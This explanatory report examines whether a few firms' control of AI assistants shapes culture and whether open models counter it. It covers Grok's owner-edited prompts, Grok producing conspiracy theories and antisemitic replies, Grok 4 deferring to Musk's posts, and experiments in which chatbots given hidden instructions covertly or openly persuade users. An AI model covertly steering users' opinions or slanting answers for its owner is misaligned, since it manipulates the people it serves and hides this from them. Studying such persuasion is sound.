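# Control of AI and digital content by a few large companies, and whether open models offset it

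## The argument about AI companies and culture, and the terms it uses

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that answer questions and write text in ordinary language. More than a billion people use them, and a handful of companies in the United States and China own the most popular ones. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether this gives those companies too much influence over culture, opinion and news. Some see open models, which anyone can download, run and alter, as a remedy. Others doubt that open models make content more varied, or think releasing them is too dangerous.

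The best-known advocate of open models as the remedy is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind present-day AI. He first made the case as chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, an article in The Decoder from when Llama 2 was Meta's current language model, covered posts in which he warned that regulating open AI would let a few US and Chinese companies control AI platforms. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote. Meta had its own reasons to like the argument. It gave its Llama models away, and The Decoder suggested that it might want them to become a standard base for other companies' products, as Google's Android is on phones, and then earn money from services.

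LeCun has since left Meta. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up, and a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). His argument hardly changed when he changed jobs, so it is difficult to dismiss as Meta's corporate position. He is not disinterested, though, because AMI Labs is a bet that systems that can predict events in the physical world will replace the kind of language model OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

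### LeCun's argument

LeCun gave a full recent version of the argument in a keynote at the United Nations in New York. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported on the speech on 23 June 2026, and an automatically generated United Nations transcript records it at length. The summary below draws mainly on that speech, with some additions from his other appearances that year.

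1. AI assistants will mediate most of the information that people receive. People already put their questions to an assistant and skip the primary source, LeCun told the UN audience, and he expects smart glasses and similar devices to keep an assistant with them all day.
2. Every assistant is biased. "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system," he said in the same speech. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he likened the bias in a model to the bias in a newspaper, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported.
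3. The assistants belong to "a handful of companies on the West Coast of the US and China".
4. Culture and democracy therefore need many different assistants. LeCun told a British parliamentary group in January 2026 that they need them "for the same reason we need a high diversity of news media", a remark that comes from the CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026).
5. Only open models make many assistants affordable. Most countries lack the money or the specialists to build a large language model of their own, but they could adapt one that somebody else had built and released. Maddyness quoted LeCun at VivaTech in June 2026 calling for an open model on which "anyone could build their own specialized assistant". Project Tapestry, which he launched with an industry coalition called the AI Alliance, is his attempt to build it.

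The second premise is the easiest to accept, because someone has to choose the text a model is trained on and decide which answers count as good, and no choice is neutral. How much the bias matters depends on how much slanted answers influence readers.

The newspaper comparison in the fourth premise is helpful but inexact. Readers can compare how two newspapers covered a story, but an assistant's answers are private and vary between users, and its owner can change how it answers without telling anyone. If anything, this makes the worry about assistants stronger than the worry about newspapers. It also means that having many assistants would not guarantee variety, because nobody could easily tell whether they differed.

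Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. LeCun presents open models as the only way to get many assistants, and he calls their victory inevitable. He cites the internet of the late 1990s as a precedent, when anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies like Sun Microsystems, until cheap hardware and open-source software displaced them. The precedent fits the software better than the computing, because free web software ran on ordinary machines, whereas large language models need, by LeCun's own account, enormous computing power and memory. Amandeep Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who introduced him, also favours open source but said, "Access is not the same as capability." Gill wants countries to invest in skills and computing power as well.

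LeCun also said in the speech that in the end "people will just use the best system that's around", which is in tension with the idea that open models spread control. If he is right, an open model has to match or beat the closed ones before it can spread control at all. If it then became the most widely used, most of the world's assistants would be adaptations of one shared base, which might pass its tendencies on to all of them.

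### How companies build and serve a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this using a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights a little each time to make the right token more probable. The resulting general-purpose model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

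Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of examples. LeCun and Manyika discuss two common methods. In one, experts write good answers to sample questions and the developer trains the model on them. In the other, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces many answers, people rate them, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that scored well. Much of an assistant's tone, and its handling of political or dangerous questions, comes from fine-tuning.

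A company serves the model by running it on its own or rented computers and offering access through an app or a paid interface. It usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question and users normally do not see. It may also add a search tool that feeds web pages into the answer, and filters that block some requests. A model's safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Retraining the weights takes computing power and time, but an owner can also change the model's answers by rewriting the system prompt, which takes minutes.

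A user's options depend on how the owner released the model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the owner's app or paid interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but the owner usually doesn't release the training data. An open-source model, as the Open Source Initiative defines the term, comes with weights, code and enough information about the data to rebuild the model. Many people, including LeCun, call both downloadable kinds "open source". "Open model" is a convenient term for both when the difference does not matter.

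| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On machines the owner chooses | On any machine large enough | On any machine large enough |
| Changing its behaviour | By instructions, or by fine-tuning if the owner offers it | By fine-tuning the weights directly | By fine-tuning, or by rebuilding it with different data |
| Removing safeguards | Only by tricking the model | Possible | Possible |
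| Keeping a version the owner has dropped | Not possible | Possible | Possible |
| Learning what went into it | Only what the owner discloses | Usually only what the owner discloses | Enough to rebuild it |

A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise adapting another model. Licences can restrict what people may lawfully do with an open-weight model or its derivatives, but the file will still run if someone breaks the licence.

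Hrant Kostanyan, writing in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), compares using closed weights to renting and using open weights to owning. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a company that has publicly backed open weights, but the comparison is fair. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, Maddyness reported. Foreign customers had no copy to fall back on. If they had been running a downloaded model, neither the company nor the government could have switched it off remotely. That protection also worries people concerned about misuse, because it extends to everyone who holds the weights, whatever their purpose.

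### Four places where control can sit

A company can influence what people read through control of chips and computing power, as well as through the model itself. Whoever owns the data centres has a large say in who can train a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and who can run one for millions of users. Publishing weights does not change this. LeCun conceded the point to the British parliamentary group, saying that some assistants would run on people's own devices "but most of it will have to run somewhere in the cloud". A country that adapts an open model and runs it on rented American servers depends on the server owner instead of the model's developer. This dependence may be milder, because the country can move the model to another provider.

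The app or search page through which a model reaches people can also matter a great deal, as Google's Gemini shows. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* reported in August 2026 that the app had just passed a billion monthly users, even though Google's new flagship model was late and rivals had launched models widely considered more powerful. According to Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app*, most of that adoption came from the installation of the app on Android devices. This counts against LeCun's remark that people simply use the best system. Many seem to use the one already on their phone, and an open model would not be installed there just because it was better.

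The last place is the content used for training. A model can learn a language or a tradition only from the text its developer has, so publishers, archives and websites hold some power, as do the companies that collect from them. LeCun's plan addresses this by having each country digitise its own cultural material and help train a shared model without handing the material over. Open weights alone do less, because outsiders can add new material through fine-tuning, but developers usually don't disclose what they originally selected.

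So the release of weights loosens control over the model, and only indirectly over the computing power, the app or the content.

### How concentrated the market is

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, most of them presumably on ChatGPT, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) of 29 September. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had gained 350 million users in a year and passed 1 billion a month, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Google's AI Mode, which answers questions inside its search engine, had passed 1 billion monthly users by July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. These figures shouldn't be added together, because one is weekly and the others monthly, and many people must appear in all of them. They also measure reach, whereas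 LeCun's first premise is about the share of a person's information that passes through an assistant, which could be small for somebody who opens Gemini twice a month.

The usual figure for business use is that three providers hold about 88% of the market. Kostanyan repeated it in September 2026 as their share of US enterprises' use of AI through APIs, the paid interfaces by which one company's software sends requests to another company's model. The figure comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, an annual market report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 and asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. It weighted the replies by the scale of each business and checked them against published financial results, so the 88% is an estimate of money spent. Anthropic, in which Menlo is an investor, came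 out at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%.

The figure is also out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published on 3 November, gives Anthropic 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, a total of 95%. Open models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier. Price explains almost all of the difference between their shares of spending and usage. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the same survey. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would cost about 4% of the money. Usage is therefore a better measure of how much text the leading companies' models produce, and their share of it is probably a good deal smaller than 95%.

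US companies that choose open models mostly choose Chinese ones. 岳 puts the Chinese share of US enterprise spending on open models at 89%. Moonshot's Kimi models receive 61% of the spending, and Meta's Llama receives 7%. A year earlier, Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models made up roughly a tenth of enterprise open-model use. This shift complicates LeCun's third premise, because US businesses that leave American closed models are mostly moving to models from China, the other country on his list, although they hold, or can hold, the weights.

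Other surveys rank the companies differently:

- a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56% of enterprise spending.
- Payment data from the financial technology company Ramp, in 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*, show 43.5% of US businesses using Anthropic and 39.7% using OpenAI in August 2026.
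- Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked which platform businesses mainly build their AI agents on. Of the 162 that named one, 33% said OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

These surveys measure different things, so they do not contradict one another, but their differences are a reason to distrust any single ranking. The same few companies lead in all of them, though their order changes even within Menlo's own series, where OpenAI fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025 and Google rose from 7% to 21% and then fell to 9%. The market is concentrated, but its leaders can still lose their position, which is some reassurance to a business worried about prices. It is less reassuring to LeCun, who objects to how few owners there are, regardless of which one is ahead.

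The enterprise figures are weaker evidence about culture than their popularity suggests. Coding is the largest application in Menlo's 2026 report, at $34 billion of a $77.3 billion market for AI applications. A company's choice of model for writing software is poor evidence of where its employees get their news. The consumer figures are rough, but they are more directly relevant to the argument.

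### The objections

Critics have two main objections to open models as a remedy. They argue that open models may not make content more diverse, because developers train them on similar text by similar methods and people adapt the same few base models. They also argue that open release creates safety risks, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights.

The first objection is about homogenisation, the narrowing of the range of content that people or models produce. A related danger is monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same model or near copies of it. Kostanyan cites this danger against the closed companies, giving the US corn blight and the worldwide computer outage caused by the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024 as examples of one weakness spreading through a whole system. But the same reasoning applies equally to many assistants built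 on one open model.

LeCun replies to the second objection that the dangers are "very, very widely overstated". He compares limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century, and in an October 2026 interview he professed "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Kostanyan answers more carefully. He accepts that openness carries risks and asks about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is a better question, but its answer depends on which other tools are available. A model that adds little risk when equally capable closed models are freely available might add a great deal if their owners restrict them.

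Neither side can win this argument in general terms, because the owner's power, users' ability to avoid it and the danger of misuse all vary from one model to another. This report therefore examines nine cases from 2022 to 2026 to establish who could change the content people saw, who could refuse or undo the change, and how much that ability reduced safety.

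## Grok: how an owner changed a chatbot's answers, and how far such changes move opinion

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. Grok launched in November 2023 and is available on X, the social network Musk also owns, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a short public reply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted in May 2025 that many people use it to settle arguments. Grok's answers on political subjects changed abruptly several times in 2025, and users and reporters could follow the changes because the replies were public. Grok is probably the best-documented example of the power that worries LeCun.

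### How a system prompt changes answers

A system prompt is ordinary text, and the model calculates each word of its answer from the prompt and the user's question. If the prompt tells the model to distrust newspapers, that instruction makes some answers more likely and others less likely in every conversation until someone deletes it.

Editing the prompt is quick but crude. One sentence affects every topic, and its writer cannot foresee how it will combine with what the model learned in training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said a single sentence "can fundamentally change the way these systems respond" (quoted in Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

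Companies routinely edit their chatbots' prompts, and most edits are harmless. Platformer gave the example of Anthropic's Claude, whose prompt ran to 17,000 words and included a line saying that Donald Trump was president. The model could not have learned this from its training text, which stopped in October 2024.

### The incidents of 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its "thought process". Its response mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", Czopek reported. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that there had been a change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out.

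Grok's answers did not fully return to what they had been. In April, tests showed that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other adjustment outside the prompt. No outsider could check this, and answers can also shift when a company updates a model for unrelated reasons. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose its other means of control.

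Early on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. For several hours, Grok inserted passages about "white genocide" in South Africa into its answers to questions about a baseball player's pay, a picture of a dog and the renaming of a streaming service. The phrase refers to a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, and Musk has repeatedly amplified that theory. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it. The replies stopped the same day, and many were deleted.

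xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, Platformer wrote, and then blamed an "unauthorized modification" without naming who had made it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the edited prompt, which reportedly instructed Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. The evidence for that wording is poor, because the alleged text came from Grok itself, which gave it to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, and chatbots can easily invent such text. By 21 May Grok was citing mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

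The July edits, by contrast, were company policy. In June Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Over the 4 July weekend xAI added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well supported. The prompts were now public, so The Verge could report the new lines on 7 July. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, said the new instructions were more aggressive than those of two months earlier, which had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authorities and media.

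On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies. It linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with it and called itself "MechaHitler". Users circulated screenshots, and xAI removed posts and temporarily took Grok offline. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A troll account had indeed provoked some of the posts, but people had presumably tried to provoke Grok before the edit too. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. A week later it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

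Musk launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Within two days users saw from a log of its reasoning and searches that, when asked for its opinion on abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Musk's posts first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quoted one query, "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The computer scientist Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction for it in the system prompt. He thought the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treated Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

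xAI's account, which Willison (2025) copied onto his blog, was much the same. The company added a line telling Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It also told Grok not to look itself up on the web, because when people asked for its surname it had been finding the MechaHitler meme and repeating it.

Only part of this was deliberate. Somebody intentionally wrote the February and May instructions, though xAI disowned both, and the company chose the July wording. Nobody seems to have ordered the praise of Hitler or the searches for Musk's opinions. Intent matters for assigning blame, but it matters little to a reader who asked Grok 4 about abortion and got an answer that relied on Musk's posts. The unplanned behavior also extends LeCun's argument, because an owner can apparently influence a model just by being famous enough to appear in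 its training text.

It is uncertain how much Musk personally directed the changes to Grok's answers. The clearest link is an exchange described in Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a subject Musk campaigns on.

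### Measurements of Grok's politics

To measure the overall drift, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. xAI's updates changed Grok's answers quickly but imprecisely. By 11 July 2025 they had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and the answers to about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

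The reporters also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial prompt. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that most of the slant at that time came from the prompt. But rerunning old prompts does not restore the model's old weights, so that test would have missed any changes xAI made by retraining.

The evidence from 2026 on whether Grok's owner changed its political answers is mixed. In June, The Washington Post tested several chatbots (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). Grok gave left-leaning answers on many topics, but all its answers on trans rights were right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. The Decoder interpreted this as a sign that someone had intervened on that topic (*Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*). That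 is possible, but results on a single topic are weak evidence for it.

Researchers at Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that the figure for Grok was nearly 52%, and that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right while those of the other three favoured the left.

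*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) analyses data from a research team called Convovo. On 21 October the team asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked each model three times per race, with web search on and an instruction not to dodge the question. Among the answers that picked a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Each model also refused more than a fifth of the time. When the team turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

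Convovo got these figures through the API. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so their users would not have seen the recommendations. A lean also doesn't show that the owner put it there. OpenAI's model was more one-sided than Grok, and a model can pick up a lean, without anyone ordering it, from its training text or from the people who rate its answers.

xAI has also used its model to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its wording can reach people who never visit it. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In a February 2026 snapshot of 1,162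 of the politicians, 89% of the Republicans' biographies sat to the right of Wikipedia's version, while the Democrats' had hardly moved on average.

Koch and Posztos found an explanation other than party bias in the politicians' voting records. Grokipedia's articles on the most conservative politicians leaned further right and those on the most liberal ones further left, perhaps because the model describes each politician as that politician's supporters would. The study detected no extra favour toward Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, but it included only 27 of them and could have missed a small effect. The program also cannot distinguish between describing a conservative position and endorsing it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of articles, cites two earlier studies in which both encyclopedias leaned left and Grokipedia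 was modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

### Pressure from governments

A government can also press AI companies to change their chatbots' answers, and this is easier when there are fewer suppliers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal procurement. Schaul wrote that the order required chatbots to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that Democrats feared it would tilt them to the right.

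The order covers what the federal government buys, and a supplier could meet it with a separate system prompt for government customers, much as xAI offered businesses a version without its editorial prompt. Its neutrality standard is harder to meet. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues, as LeCun does, that developers cannot remove bias completely, and it rejects demands for conservative values presented as neutrality. If that is right, no supplier can prove that its model is neutral, and a company that wants the contract has a reason to make its model lean the way the buyer prefers. State censorship in Chinese models is a more direct form of the same pressure.

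### An experiment on covert persuasion

All of this matters much more if slanted answers change what people think. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this outside the laboratory. They built their own chatbot platform, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users. Participants first used it for four weeks with no manipulation, to get used to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

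- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot.
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where relevant. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because they expected few Americans to have fixed views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

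Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also converted these attitudes into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, a method they devised after the fact. By that measure, the covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The uncertainty range for the covert shift is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its effect on votes may have been zero.

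The covert chatbot's main problem was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of its users had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The argument had little effect on those who received it, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation with the covert chatbot, against 212 with the open one.

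Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks.

This is strong evidence against one version of the fear, that an owner can change opinions by slipping views into conversations about something else. It is weaker evidence about Grok's July edits, or about news questions in general, because there the user raises the subject and the slanted text answers the question. A side experiment in the same study comes closer to that situation. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes toward social media moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect for basic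 income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

How far such changes move opinion depends a good deal on how often people ask chatbots about politics. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% on elections or voting. The share is probably higher for Grok on X, where people bring it into political arguments.

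### AI against expert persuaders

AI is very good at persuading people once a conversation has begun. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

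| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, had three weeks' notice and paid time to prepare, and could win £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but the practice did not significantly improve their results.

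The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

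In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by just under 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

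Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if campaigns come to depend on AI persuaders, the companies that own the models can favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The covert experiment did not test this power. Open models would help because a campaign could run one without a supplier's consent, but a fraudster could do the same.

### What the experiments cannot settle

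Neither design can show much about the effects of years of use. Participants in the basic income study had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the covert argument began, and they knew they might encounter persuasive material. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small. Someone who consults an assistant daily for ten years might trust it much more, although weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

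Many Americans are unfamiliar with basic income, but most people can form a view of it from what they already think about work and welfare. That is harder with a distant war or a candidate for local office, where an assistant's answer may be the first thing somebody learns. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). This is consistent with the concern that assistants have more influence on unfamiliar subjects, but doesn't establish it. Velez and colleagues expect effects on polarised issues to be smaller than those they found in their own study.

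Neither study tested omission, although Grok's February instruction worked by leaving sources out. A person who never sees a fact has nothing to react against. Omission also avoids the covert chatbot's main difficulty, which is finding an opening in the conversation.

One percentage point of a billion users is ten million people, but applying the effect to all of them assumes that an uncertain average from one American issue holds everywhere. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. They deliberately kept their hidden instruction restrained and changed only the system prompt. A company could also train the model itself to be more persuasive, at a greater risk of users noticing.

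### Changes that might have gone unnoticed

One reply to this worry is that publicity and competition quickly corrected Grok. xAI reversed the February instruction once users complained, the May replies stopped within hours, and the company changed Grok 4's prompt within a week of the model's launch. Rivals had good reason to publicize the failures, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly mocked xAI over the May episode. Users who dislike one company's slant can switch to another chatbot, and the covert chatbot's lower ratings suggest that some would.

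But people caught these changes because they were unusually visible. Grok's replies on X were public, the May ones were absurdly off topic, and the February instruction and the searches for Musk's posts appeared in reasoning that Grok displayed to users. A mild change to private answers, on the subject the user had asked about, would lack all of these signs. Platformer expected later interventions to become "more subtle, relevant, and personalized". The corrections were also less complete than they looked, because softened answers remained in April and xAI restored an earlier prompt on 15 July.

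Publishing system prompts helps outsiders spot changes, as the quick discovery of the July wording shows, but it does not cover everything a company can change. In October 2026 Convovo noticed that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens that the team had not written and could neither read nor remove. They may only be instructions for using the search tool, but nobody outside xAI can confirm it. A published prompt also would not reveal a change inside the model. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation by finding and amplifying the part of the model that represented the bridge, without relying on the prompt.

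Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits, arguing that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes. Auditors could ask the same questions every week and look for shifts. This should work well for inserted opinions but less well for omissions, because an auditor has to know what is missing. Auditors often use the API, and Convovo's test showed that the app can answer differently. A downloaded model is easier to check because its weights stay the same and anyone can ask it an old question again. But a company that offers that model through an app still writes the system prompt, which also shapes the answers.

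## Google's AI Overviews: answers shown in place of links

Google shows AI answers to people who only meant to search, whereas Grok answers only when people open it or tag it in a post. An AI Overview is a short text that a language model writes and Google places above the links on many results pages. Google made AI Overviews standard for US users in May 2024, and by June 2026 they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. AI Overviews give Google a kind of influence that xAI lacks, because the websites Google takes its answers from also get much of their traffic from Google.

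### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google does not publish full details of how AI Overviews work. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) reconstructed the main steps from Google's descriptions and from 55,393 trending searches they ran from the United States in March and April 2026.

1. Somebody types a query, and Google's software estimates whether an AI answer would add anything and whether it can produce a good one. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.
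2. The software retrieves relevant pages from Google's index, its searchable record of the web. Google says it uses "top web results", yet 29.8% of the sites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.
3. A custom version of Gemini writes an answer from the retrieved pages. Developers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, and they use it to keep a model to what its sources contain.
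4. Google attaches links to sources, typically eight. Few of them are visible at first. In 2025 a desktop page highlighted three at most, and a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more", as Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, noted.
5. Google puts the answer on the page, usually at the top.

Google makes the decisions at every step, starting with whether an Overview appears at all, and users are unlikely to notice when one doesn't. Google says it holds Overviews back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects. Xu and colleagues found them on only 7.5% of politics searches but on 26.6% of health searches, so the caution is not uniform. Holding back on politics may well be prudent, but it is an editorial decision. Google doesn't publish the criteria, and outsiders can detect the practice only by running thousands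 of searches.

### The effect on clicks

The best-known evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), based on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. The researchers reran the group's 68,879 different Google searches in April and found that 18% produced an Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

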